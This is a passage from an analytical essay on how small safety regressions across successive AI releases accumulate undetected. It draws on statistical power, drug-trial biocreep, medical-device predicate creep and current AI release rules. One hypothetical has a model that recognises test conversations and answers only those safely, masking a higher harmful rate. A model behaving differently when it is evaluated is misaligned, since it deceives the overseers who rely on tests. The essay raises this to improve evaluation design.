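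## What a test of one release can and cannot detect

In the twenty-release example, the developer's own safety tests never detected the drift. After each test, the developer could truthfully report no detectable difference between the new model and the last one, and customers might conclude that nothing had changed. But the developer chooses how many conversations to check and which earlier model to use for comparison, and whether a difference is detectable depends on both choices.

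### Four extra answers in two thousand

Suppose the developer checks 2,000 sensitive conversations for each model. At the true rates of 2.0% and 2.2%, it should expect about 40 harmful answers from the starting model and 44 from release 1. Both counts also vary by chance, because a different 2,000 conversations would give a different count. The standard error measures how much the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, typically varies when each comes from n conversations:

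standard error = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n) = √([0.0196 + 0.0215] / 2,000) ≈ 0.0045

The standard error of the difference between the two models is 0.45 percentage points, or about nine answers in 2,000, which is more than twice the real difference of four answers. To limit false alarms to one in twenty when the models are equally safe, a conventional two-sided 5% test flags a difference only if the counts are at least about 18 answers apart. The test has about a 7% chance of flagging release 1, barely more than its 5% chance of flagging an unchanged model.

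Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference the power of a test, and they usually aim for 80%. For each model, the developer would then need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0196 + 0.0215) / 0.002² ≈ 81,000 conversations

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% target. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, smaller steps take many more conversations to detect. If the developer split each rise of 0.2 points into two rises of 0.1, it would need about 315,000 conversations per model to detect the first one.

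A developer can also run the calculation backwards to find the smallest difference its test has an 80% chance of detecting. With 2,000 conversations per model, this is about 1.4 points, seven times what each release adds. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies the method to tests of language models, and in its worked example, collecting ten answers to each question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns developers not to pay for an experiment that could detect a gain too small to affect their choice. That is sensible advice about a single choice, but losses too small to matter individually may matter a great deal when they add up over twenty releases.

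Asking both models the same questions makes a difference between them easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 2,000 questions, both models give harmful answers to the same 36, the starting model alone fails on another 4, and release 1 alone fails on another 8. The shared failures cancel out, and the chance of flagging release 1 rises to about 21%. About 12,000 questions would then give 80% power. Grading that many answers is manageable with software, but less so if doctors have to do it.

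Reporting a range would also help. If the 2,000 separate conversations for each model produce 40 and 44 harmful answers, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.1. The developer has detected no difference, but the rate of harmful advice may still have risen by half. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) reports its null result well. Its experiment on how language models' stored memories drift found an effect of 0.009 in 172 paired cases, but was likely to detect only effects of about 0.033 or more. The paper concludes that the result fits a small real effect at least as well as no effect, and estimates that telling them apart would take 10 to 15 times as many cases.

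Repeating a weak test after every release doesn't solve the problem. If the developer in the example tests each of twenty releases on fresh conversations, it has a 73% chance of at least one alarm. A developer whose models never changed would have a 64% chance, so neither developer could conclude much from a single alarm.

### Comparing with the first model

Now suppose the developer keeps the same 2,000 conversations per model and the same 5% test, but compares each release with the starting model.

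| Release | True rate of harmful advice | Chance of a flag, compared with previous release | Chance of a flag, compared with starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 7% | 7% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 7% | 38% |
| 7 | 3.4% | 6% | 78% |
| 8 | 3.6% | 6% | 87% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 6% | 96% |
| 20 | 6.0% | 6% | Over 99% |

The difference from the starting model grows with each release, much faster than chance variation does, so by the eighth release the test will probably detect it. Kagan similarly argued that two states of pain may seem alike until the victim compares each with a third.

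An alarm at release 8 doesn't mean that release 8 did more damage than the others, since all eight contributed equally. For release 1, comparing against the starting model is no better than comparing against the previous model, because they are the same model.

Any error in measuring the starting model carries over into every later comparison. If its true rate is 2.0% but its 2,000 conversations happen to give 2.6%, release 3, with a true rate of 2.6%, would seem no worse. The developer has to measure the starting model only once, so it can do so thoroughly. If it knew the starting model's rate almost exactly, 2,000 conversations with each later model would give roughly an 80% chance of an alarm by about the fifth release.

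The choice of comparator also matters more than the threshold, because even a strict limit on how much worse each release can be than its predecessor does not limit the total increase. A rule that allows each release to be up to 0.5 points worse than its predecessor allows a rise of 10 points over twenty releases, from 2% to 12%. A rule that allows each release to be up to 1 point worse than the starting model limits the total rise to 1 point, even though its threshold is twice as large. In the example, every release satisfies the predecessor rule, but the fixed-baseline rule stops the series at release 6.

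Either rule could put the burden of proof on the developer by passing a model only if the whole confidence interval lies below the limit, rather than passing it unless the test finds a difference. A small sample would then count against the developer. With 2,000 conversations per model, the developer would have only about a 10% chance of showing that release 1 is less than 0.5 points worse than its predecessor. An 80% chance would require about 36,000 per model. This is an improvement, because developers couldn't pass by testing too little. But a developer that used large enough samples could still pass all twenty releases if each is compared with the one before it.

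### Drugs that are not much worse than the last

Medical researchers have studied this kind of drift for years. Once an effective treatment for a serious disease exists, giving trial patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. Since the new drug may be cheaper or have fewer side effects, its maker can run a non-inferiority trial, which has to show only that the drug is not worse by more than a chosen margin. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found margins of 5 to 20 percent in the trials that supported approvals.

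The new drug may then become the comparator for the next one. If each drug is slightly worse than the last, regulators could eventually approve one that works no better than a placebo, a problem researchers call biocreep.

*Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2007) gives the example of antifungal drugs for patients with a fever and too few white blood cells. Regulators approved the first in the 1970s, after trials with fewer than 100 patients that gave no reliable evidence of benefit. That drug and a reformulated version of it each succeeded in 49% of patients. A third drug, voriconazole, then succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the reformulated version. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 12 points worse to 0.1 points worse. With a margin of 15 points, voriconazole would have counted as non-inferior even though the same trial showed it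 was significantly worse. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the evidence inadequate in 2001. If the FDA had approved the drug anyway, the maker of a fourth could have tested it against voriconazole.

Wide margins also make it easier for a bad drug to pass by luck. Fleming describes a trial of 300 patients in which the standard antibiotic cures 80% and the margin is 15 points. A new antibiotic that cures only 70% has an 18% chance of passing. Cutting the margin to 10 points reduces that chance to 2.5%, but the trial then needs 672 patients to have a 90% chance of passing a drug that is as good as the standard.

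A carelessly run trial can also make a bad drug look acceptable. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because the two groups become more alike. Poor grading could similarly hide a difference between two models in a safety test. If graders miss half of the harmful answers from both models, a rise of 0.2 points will look like a rise of 0.1.

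How often biocreep happens is less clear. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of eleven trials, one against a placebo and ten against an approved drug. When each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, series rarely led to the approval of an ineffective drug. Only 6% did, even under the worst assumptions about new drugs and with the smallest trials. When the share of patients who could benefit from such drugs fell steadily, the figure reached 16.3%. When the researchers also ignored uncertainty about how well the comparator worked, it reached 48% in the worst case.

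The low figures depend partly on the design. In most of the simulations, researchers compared each new drug with the approved drug that seemed most effective, and used the whole chain of trials to estimate the new drug's effect against the original placebo. A developer that compares each model only with the last takes neither of these steps. Series were also more likely to go wrong when the placebo trial had overestimated the first drug. A bad measurement of the starting model would similarly mislead an AI developer.

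Real trials give some reassurance. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 completed trials and found that the new treatments did slightly better than the standard ones on average. Karst (2010), in *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies*, reports that GAO looked for biocreep in FDA approvals and found no evidence of it.

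But the margins did little to prevent biocreep. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) examined the margins in 174 trials. It found that if 69% of the new treatments were truly less effective than the old ones, a treatment that passed the median trial would still have a 56% chance of being less effective. So drugs seem to have largely escaped biocreep because most new ones were good enough and regulators were careful about comparators, rather than because the trials would have stopped a decline.

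One remedy is to use the same comparator throughout. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends this for networks of hospitals that test one antibiotic after another, so that nobody has to combine three separate trials to infer how the fourth drug compares with the first.

### A simulation of software updates

A series of drug trials takes years, but a software company can propose an update every month. In 2019 the FDA suggested that makers of medical software that learns from data could agree in advance on a procedure for changes, then release updates without a new review each time. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated which updates different procedures would let through.

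In their model, a manufacturer keeps proposing new versions of a program that sorts patients into ill and healthy. It may propose anything, including changes for the worse. New patient data arrive at each time point, and an automatic policy uses them to decide whether to approve a version. The program has two scores: sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Replacing version f with version f′ is acceptable if both of these conditions hold:

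- Every score of f′ is at least the same score of f minus 0.05.
- At least one score of f′ is higher than the same score of f.

A chain of acceptable updates can lead to an unacceptable result. Feng and colleagues built such a chain by making each new version 2.5 points worse on one of two scores and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which score got worse. After two updates, both scores were 1.25 points lower.

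They compared six policies. One approves every update and another approves none. Two run a 5% test of acceptability, one against the last approved version and the other against the original. The remaining two, called BAC and BABR, require each new version to be acceptable compared with all previously approved versions. Under BAC, the manufacturer also has a limited allowance of false-positive risk. Each set of tests uses up part of the allowance, which is restored only later. This keeps the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 in any window of 15 time points, where a bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved version. BABR works similarly but gives the manufacturer more allowance after a proven improvement.

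The table shows average results from 50 runs of two simulations. In one, the proposed versions steadily get worse in the way just described. In the other, they improve for fifteen time points, then alternate between declining for ten and improving for ten. The figure for bad approvals is the expected number in the worst window.

| Policy | Steady decline: bad approvals | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
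|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | Not reported | Not reported | 15.0 | 71.1% |
| Test against last approved version | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Test against original | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
| BAC | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% |

During the steady decline, testing each update against the last approved version let through about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by seven points. Testing against the original version prevented nearly all of this loss. But when the proposed updates rose and fell in quality, testing against the original did much worse. Once the software had improved well beyond its first version, this policy let it lose most of the gain, because an update much worse than the current version still compared well with the original.

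An AI developer with a fixed baseline could make the same mistake. If better training cut the rate of harmful advice from 2.0% to 0.5%, a rule that allows 1 percentage point above the starting model would still let the rate rise to 3.0%, six times the improved rate. The developer could prevent this by also comparing each release with the safest earlier model.

The stricter policies can delay good updates. When every proposed version was 4 points better than the approved one on both scores, BAC took longer to approve updates, so its average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3%, compared with 77.1% for testing against the last approved version. Feng and colleagues also found that BAC can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic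 policy.

These results show that drift can happen but don't show that it is common, because Feng and colleagues designed the declining series to provoke it. Makers of medical software may also update less often than the simulated manufacturer does. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, real updates to clinical prediction models have mostly been one-off efforts. The simulated manufacturer's frequent updates are more like those of a company that runs a chatbot.

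### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

Under the FDA's 510(k) process, a company can get a medical device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called its predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way. Over many generations, devices can become very different from the last ancestor that anyone properly tested. Researchers call this predicate creep.

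In 2008 the FDA cleared a test that identified where in the body a tumour had started. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces the test back through two predicates. Its predicate was software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, and that software's predicate was a screening kit for illegal drugs. All three used a computer to compare a patient's sample with a database.

In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg studied a much longer chain. They traced the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL implant and found 95 different devices over more than five decades. They also point out that nobody had ever assessed the safety and effectiveness of many predicates used in the 510(k) process. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) explain in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* that the implant combined three features from different predicates. Because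 the features seemed safe separately, DePuy could sell the combination without a clinical trial. The implants shed metal particles, and the company had to recall them. Under an order described in FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, makers of such implants can no longer use the 510(k) process and have had to apply for full premarket approval since 2016.

Predicate creep differs from biocreep because the devices change in kind and don't necessarily get worse. The hip implant also resembles the GPT-4o update, in which changes that each looked beneficial combined badly. Neither case shows that long ancestries are dangerous in themselves. Lefkovich and Rothenberg found 50 devices in the ancestry of a surgical robot, including forceps and systems that destroy tissue by freezing it. They note that laboratory tests of each new device usually control the risk from small changes.

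AI devices now go through the 510(k) process too. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 155 that the FDA cleared this way in 2024. Their makers relied on 141 different main predicates, of which 91 were AI devices. All but four of the 141 had also come through the 510(k) process. This shows how the chains are growing, but not whether the newer devices are less accurate.

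A company can test a new release against more than the previous version. The makers of Fibresolve, an AI system for diagnosing a lung disease, agreed with the FDA on how they would update it. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original device and be no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

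### What a fixed baseline can miss

A developer that always compares its models with the first one still needs a good test, and tests become less useful over time. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) warns that a developer who keeps reusing test data can learn its peculiarities. Later models may then score better on those questions without being any safer in other conversations. Questions can also become too easy. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) estimates that a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy, but that a comparable improvement between highly accurate systems takes about a hundred times as many to detect.

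The developer can write new questions, but then the starting model's old score is no longer a fair comparison. The developer has to test the starting model on the new questions too, so it must keep a working copy of that model, not just a record of its results.

A test also needs new questions when people start using the models differently. A test made up of questions about medicines won't detect a decline in advice about marriages. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the new version was better than the old one at some times and worse at others, because conditions kept changing. BAC then ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original version, because it had approved updates based on data that no longer applied. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) assumes a limit on how much the patient population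 changes from one period to the next, which also limits how much any model's error can grow in that time. But a limit for each period, like a limit for each release, could still let small changes in how people use a model add up over twenty periods.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose release 20 recognises two-thirds of the test conversations and answers all of those safely, but still gives harmful advice in 6.0% of the rest. Its measured rate would be 2.0%, the same as the starting model's. Testing more conversations of the same kind would make that figure more precise but no more accurate. The developer would have to make its tests harder to distinguish from real use, or check a sample of real conversations after release.

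Some harms take too long to appear in any test before release. A chatbot that makes people lonelier, for example, may do so only after months of conversations. Feng and colleagues discuss a blood test for cancer whose developer, GRAIL, checks its predictions against the diagnoses that doctors make over the next 30 months. Even that may not reveal how accurate the test is once it is in use, because patients and doctors act on the results. The number of poisonings in the twenty-release example also depends on how many people use the model, what answers users get from rival models, and how many staff the helpline has, none of which the developer can learn by testing the model before release.

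## Release rules that count accumulated harm

Developers choose their own tests, but laws and published company policies increasingly determine which harms they have to look for. Most of these rules were written for disasters. Some could also apply to a slow decline, depending on how they define a single harm and which model they use for comparison.

### One incident at a time

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". An analysis by the California State Assembly gives the definition as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one trained with an exceptional amount of computing power) will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027,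 according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the phrase "arising from a single incident" from that act too.

The phrase "materially contribute" is quite broad, since a model doesn't have to be sufficient to cause the harm. The rule can still apply to a developer when criminals or other models also played a part. But harms from separate incidents can't be added together, because the rule requires a "single incident". In the poisons helpline example, twenty releases lead to 2,000 extra poisonings a year, in separate households. No incident comes near 50 victims, so even a developer that foresaw every poisoning would have no catastrophic risk to report.

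Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reads "single incident" as applying to deaths and injuries as well as property damage. A lawyer might argue that it applies only to the property damage, in which case deaths and injuries could be added up, and the total of 2,000 would far exceed 50. Goodwin's reading fits the rest of the law's sentence better, because the sentence goes on to list what the model must be doing in the incident. The list begins with expert help in making weapons such as chemical and biological ones, and it doesn't include bad advice about medicines.

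A per-incident threshold also misses accumulated financial harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and notes that SB 53 counts damage from one incident, not a year's total. If AI models raised that cost by 1%, the extra damage would be $5 billion a year, five times the law's $1 billion threshold, though each theft could be small.

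The omission is deliberate. Goodwin describes SB 53 as aimed at catastrophic risk "rather than more immediate risks" such as bias and misinformation, and one advantage of a narrow law is that everyone can recognise a breach. Other laws, such as those on defective products, may cover ordinary injuries, but they usually require victims to show what hurt them, which the extra victims of a slightly worse model generally can't do.

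One duty in SB 53 recurs on a schedule instead of applying at each release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models (Mayer Brown, 2025). This is close to a periodic review, but it covers only internal use and relies on the same definition of catastrophe.

### Comparisons that have to end somewhere

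The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, deals directly with chains of comparisons. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It allows lighter checks for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, give or take a negligible margin, on quick benchmarks of dangerous capability, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.

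This could allow the kind of drift that medical researchers call biocreep, but the Code also restricts which models can serve as the reference. Unless the reference model was already on the market when the Code came out, it must have gone through the full risk assessment process and had its risks judged acceptable.

Suppose release 1 qualifies as similarly safe to the starting model and therefore skips independent outside evaluation. If regulators decide that this lighter process is not the full process, release 1 can't be the reference for release 2. The developer then has to compare each new release with the starting model, and that comparison gets harder to pass as the releases differ more from it. If regulators accept the lighter process as full, the developer can compare each release with the previous one. The Code's value against accumulated harm therefore depends heavily on how strictly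 regulators read the word "full".

Even on the strict reading, the restriction only ensures that the developer compares release 8 with the right model. Quick benchmarks can still miss small differences because they have too few questions.

### Baselines that companies have already fixed

The three best-known American developers already use fixed baselines in some of their rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses a 2021 baseline for biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could replace one of the few specialists able to design a new biological weapon. To judge what a team could do without the model, it suggests imagining a world with only the best AI of 2023. Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking concerns "additional expected harm at severe scale", which Anterola and colleagues report is relative to a world without generative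 AI. Under rules like these, a model can't pass just because the one before it was nearly as dangerous.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research applies to a series of models. A developer can reach it in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost. The second is for overall AI progress to run at double the expected rate, with automation as a plausible cause, even if nobody can identify which model caused the speedup. The pace must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models before AI did much of the research.

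These thresholds concern extreme dangers. For slower harms, a company's choice of which subjects to track matters more. OpenAI's April 2025 framework said the company would track a capability only if the severe harm it could lead to was, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it at once or that nobody could feasibly remedy it. The same revision dropped persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked since 2023. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

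A gradual, reversible shift in people's opinions would fail that criterion almost by definition. The criterion is sensible because a harm that grows slowly leaves time to respond. But someone has to notice the harm first, and a company that compares each model only with the last may not notice for years. For persuasion, the harm missed so far may be modest, since eight weeks of covert argument achieved little in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. There is no comparable evidence for loneliness or a slow loss of professional skill. Unlike that criterion, the EU's Code does cover persuasion, listing harmful manipulation among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

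### Reports on all the models at once

Anthropic has gone furthest towards reviewing its models together. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that covers "all publicly deployed models", along with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Under the policy, the reports don't accompany each release.

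For each kind of threat, the report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It must also give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic may still argue that its own models add little to what rivals have done. But if the industry's risk is high and that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the report.

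Anthropic said when it introduced the reports in February 2026 that they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The policy requires an assessment of each model, lets the company group similar models, and calls for an overall verdict, but it gives no method for combining the assessments into that verdict.

The August 2026 report came closer to a sum, at least in its definition of misalignment risk (the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions). The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes the report as defining this risk as the total expected harm from the models it covers. It covered two, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) allots about one page of that chapter to all the other models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepted the definition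 as an accounting identity but wrote that he didn't know how to calculate the sum or what to do with it.

Anthropic didn't do the sum either. It based its rating of "low" on a series of claims, for example that its models would probably struggle to hide bad behaviour. In February the rating had been "very low", as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. So the reports can show a rise, but Anthropic attributed this one to greater uncertainty. Ratings in words are also coarse, so risk could grow for several reports in a row and still be rated "low".

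Periodic reviews can also reveal faults in how a company runs its models, which a test of a new model might miss because the fault isn't in the model itself. The August report disclosed one that made the headline of Constantin's article. Filters against bioweapon requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, over about eleven months.

The policy has a weaker rule for the months between reports. A new public model needs its own published risk analysis only if it is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. None of twenty small steps would meet that condition. The next Risk Report would cover them all, but only if the harm was catastrophic. Misleading advice about medicines falls under Anthropic's other policies.

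### Counting by the year and by the total

Accountants faced this problem long before AI developers did. In September 2006, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, published Staff Accounting Bulletin 108 on how companies should measure accounting errors. Its main example is a company that adds $20 too much to a recorded debt each year for five years, which raises the question of whether the error in the fifth year is $20 or $100.

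Both answers had respectable support. Under the "rollover" method, an accountant counts only the error that arose during the year, which is $20. Under the "iron curtain" method, the accountant counts the whole error now on the balance sheet, which is $100. Companies need to correct only errors large enough to matter to investors. A company that used the rollover method could therefore let a small error grow for years and truthfully report each year that the year's error was trivial.

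The iron curtain method has the opposite weakness. Suppose the company notices its mistake in the sixth year and removes the whole $100 at once. The balance sheet is now correct, so the iron curtain method shows no error, but that year's profit is $100 too high. The SEC staff therefore told companies in the bulletin to measure errors both ways and to correct the accounts if either result was large enough to matter.

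A release rule could likewise limit both how much worse a model may be than its predecessor and how much worse it may be than the starting model. The limit relative to the starting model catches the steady rise from 2.0%. The limit relative to the predecessor catches a sudden loss of an earlier improvement, which a comparison with the starting model can miss, as it did in the simulations by Feng and colleagues.

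The bulletin also let companies correct old errors in the first year by adjusting their opening balances, without reissuing past years' accounts. An AI regulator that introduced a fixed baseline could similarly let developers declare how far their models had drifted before the limit took effect. Otherwise, the developers with the most to disclose would have the strongest reason to resist the rule.

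The analogy's one serious limit is that an accountant who finds the records can calculate the accumulated error to the dollar, while a developer can only estimate a rate.

### Four rules and twenty releases

Once a rule specifies both the comparison and the limit, we can work out where it would stop the series. In the example, each quarterly release raises the rate of harmful advice by 0.2 percentage points and adds an expected 100 poisonings a year. The table includes an ordinary per-release limit for comparison.

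| Rule | First release it blocks | Highest rate | Expected extra poisonings a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.25 points worse than the previous release | None | 6.0% | 2,000 |
| No worse than the starting model | 1 | 2.0% | 0 |
| At most 1.5 points worse than the starting model | 8 | 3.4% | 700 |
| Yearly review that halts the series if the total rise exceeds 1.5 points | 9 | 3.6% | 800 |
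| At most 0.4 points of added harm in any year | None | 6.0%, after ten years instead of five | 2,000 |

The limit of 1.5 points applies to the total rise across all releases. The first seven releases added 1.4 points, and the eighth would take the total to 1.6. The developer could still release the eighth model if it cut that model's rise to 0.1 points, or repaired enough of an earlier flaw to make room for the full 0.2. After that, it can release any number of models as long as each one is no worse overall than the last.

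People who place the fault in the series will find this the most natural of the rules, because it sets a stopping point in advance. It also suits defenders of single releases who accept a tolerable level of risk, since it leaves the first seven releases blameless. People who judge releases by expected harm have reason to be less happy with it. On their view, release 1 does as much expected damage as release 8, yet the rule allows the first without charge and forbids the eighth altogether. They might prefer a charge on every release, perhaps one that paid for the helpline's extra staff, with a budget as a backup in case the charge was too low.

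A fixed baseline that allows no worsening at all is stricter than the series view requires. It makes most sense for behavior where people have no reason to accept any worsening, such as a model's willingness to help someone plan a murder.

The yearly review fits both the idea that releases can be wrong as a set and Tenenbaum and Raffman's claim that a pattern can be at fault when none of its parts is. Reviewers look at everything in service and can order the company to withdraw an old model, which a test of the next release doesn't allow. But a yearly review can catch a problem late. In the table, the reviews happen to fall after releases 4 and 8. If they fell after releases 7 and 11, four releases would exceed the limit before anyone checked.

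A budget also needs a unit. A limit on the rate of harmful answers doesn't account for how many people use the model. Suppose the limit is instead 150,000 more harmful answers a month than the starting model would have given in the same conversations. With ten million sensitive conversations a month, that equals 1.5 points. If use doubles to twenty million, the monthly excess over the starting model is 120,000 at the third release and 160,000 at the fourth, so the budget runs out four releases earlier. The product's popularity doesn't make the extra answers less harmful to the people who get them, though developers may complain that this limit punishes success.

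The developer then has to measure the total. With 2,000 test conversations per model, the standard error is about 0.5 points, so the developer could easily measure the true rise of 1.6 points at release 8 as 1.1 or 2.1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 54,000 conversations per model. If a regulator counted the top of the confidence interval against the budget, developers could decide whether more testing was worth the extra room in the budget.

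### Putting a number on expected harm

Harmful answers are only the underlying quantity, and a budget would ideally limit the harm itself. Anterola and colleagues propose a way to calculate it for hacking and biological weapons. For each pathway j by which someone could do harm, expected harm is the number of attempts a year, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success:

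E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

The harm that AI adds is the difference between the world with AI and a baseline without it, summed over all the pathways:

ΔE[H] = Σⱼ (E[Hⱼ, with AI] − E[Hⱼ, baseline])

They measure expected harm over a year, so many small losses count as much as one large loss of the same total. They then multiply that harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through the company's own public service, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for open weights.

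The same formula works for the medical example, with the starting model as the baseline. There are 120 million sensitive conversations a year, release 20 gives harmful advice in 4 percentage points more of them than the starting model did, and on average one extra harmful answer in 2,400 poisons somebody:

120,000,000 × 0.04 × 1/2,400 = 2,000 poisonings a year

Anterola and colleagues also show why equal improvements in a dangerous skill may not do equal harm. They multiply the chances of success at each stage of an attack, because a hacker usually has to complete several stages in order. If an attack has four stages, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack works 6.25% of the time. If four successive models each raise the chance at a different stage to 60%, the overall chance rises to 7.5%, then 9%, 10.8% and almost 13%. The fourth model adds 2.2 percentage points and the first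 adds 1.25, although they made the same improvement, because the fourth builds on what the others did. A limit on total expected harm would account for this difference, unlike a limit on each model's technical progress.

Anterola and colleagues call their hacking figures illustrative priors. Those figures rest on an estimate of $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers found too little evidence to set any number for biological weapons. They don't intend the calculation to be used to decide whether a company may release a model, and it couldn't be used that way at present.

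A baseline without AI can also be too lenient. If people used to guess their doses and even a mediocre chatbot is safer than guessing, AI has reduced poisonings overall. Successive models could then get worse for years before they did more harm than having no AI. In such cases, it is better to compare each new model with the starting model or the safest model so far.

### One limit for many developers

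A company that stays within its own budget can't stop nineteen others from using up theirs. Anthropic gives this as the reason for changing its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and admits it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

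Suppose the twenty companies that release on the same day share a budget of 1.5 points equally, so that each gets 0.075 points. The rate across the market then reaches 3.5% instead of 6.0%. It passes two of the helpline's breaking points (2.1%, 3.1%, 4.1% and 5.1%) instead of all four, so there are 1,000 extra poisonings a year instead of 2,000. The case for such a limit doesn't require any company to show that its own restraint would have saved someone. That makes it attractive to people who think releases can be wrong as members of a set, and Kahn thinks everyone has a duty to help build institutions of this kind. An expected-harm theorist can also support the limit because it prevents poisonings.

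Developers have recently begun to call for joint limits, but on capability and speed rather than accumulated harm. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its October roadmap that rules against deploying dangerous models may also need to cover how fast development proceeds. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlined legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI that improves itself and a way to pace the most advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

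Limits on release speed are useful when society can learn to absorb the harm. If the helpline can train new staff within a year, slower releases may prevent most of the poisonings. But a speed limit alone does not cap the total harm, as the last row of the table shows.

On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a fixed baseline. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Human ability changes slowly, so a company couldn't get past a limit by taking small steps from one model to the next.

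It is hard to decide what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, since that can make a model more capable without improving its score. Kaplan's objection would apply even more strongly to accumulated harm, because a model can become more flattering, or more careless about doses, without any change in its perplexity.

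### Benefits, newcomers and round numbers

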